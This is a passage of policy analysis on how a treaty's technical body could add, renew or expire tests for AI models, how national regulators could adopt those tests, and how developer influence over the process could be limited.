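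This power needs limits, because governments used guidance to give American groups their tax exemption. The technical body could add or replace tests, but exempting a country or dropping a risk from the list would require a treaty amendment. New tests could expire after two years unless the body renewed them, so that developers did not keep running tests that no longer suited their models.

Many parliaments will hesitate to accept tests that nobody has written yet, and some constitutions may forbid it. A national law could instead let the country's regulator adopt each new test within a month. This would be slower than automatic adoption, and a regulator under political pressure could delay, but the country would not have to wait a year for a new law each time.

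A fast procedure also gives developers more influence, since they employ many of the people who understand the tests. To limit this, the body could publish each draft with companies' comments and bar experts from voting on tests that affect a recent employer. Because there are so few qualified testers, the voting rule might leave too few experts for some votes.
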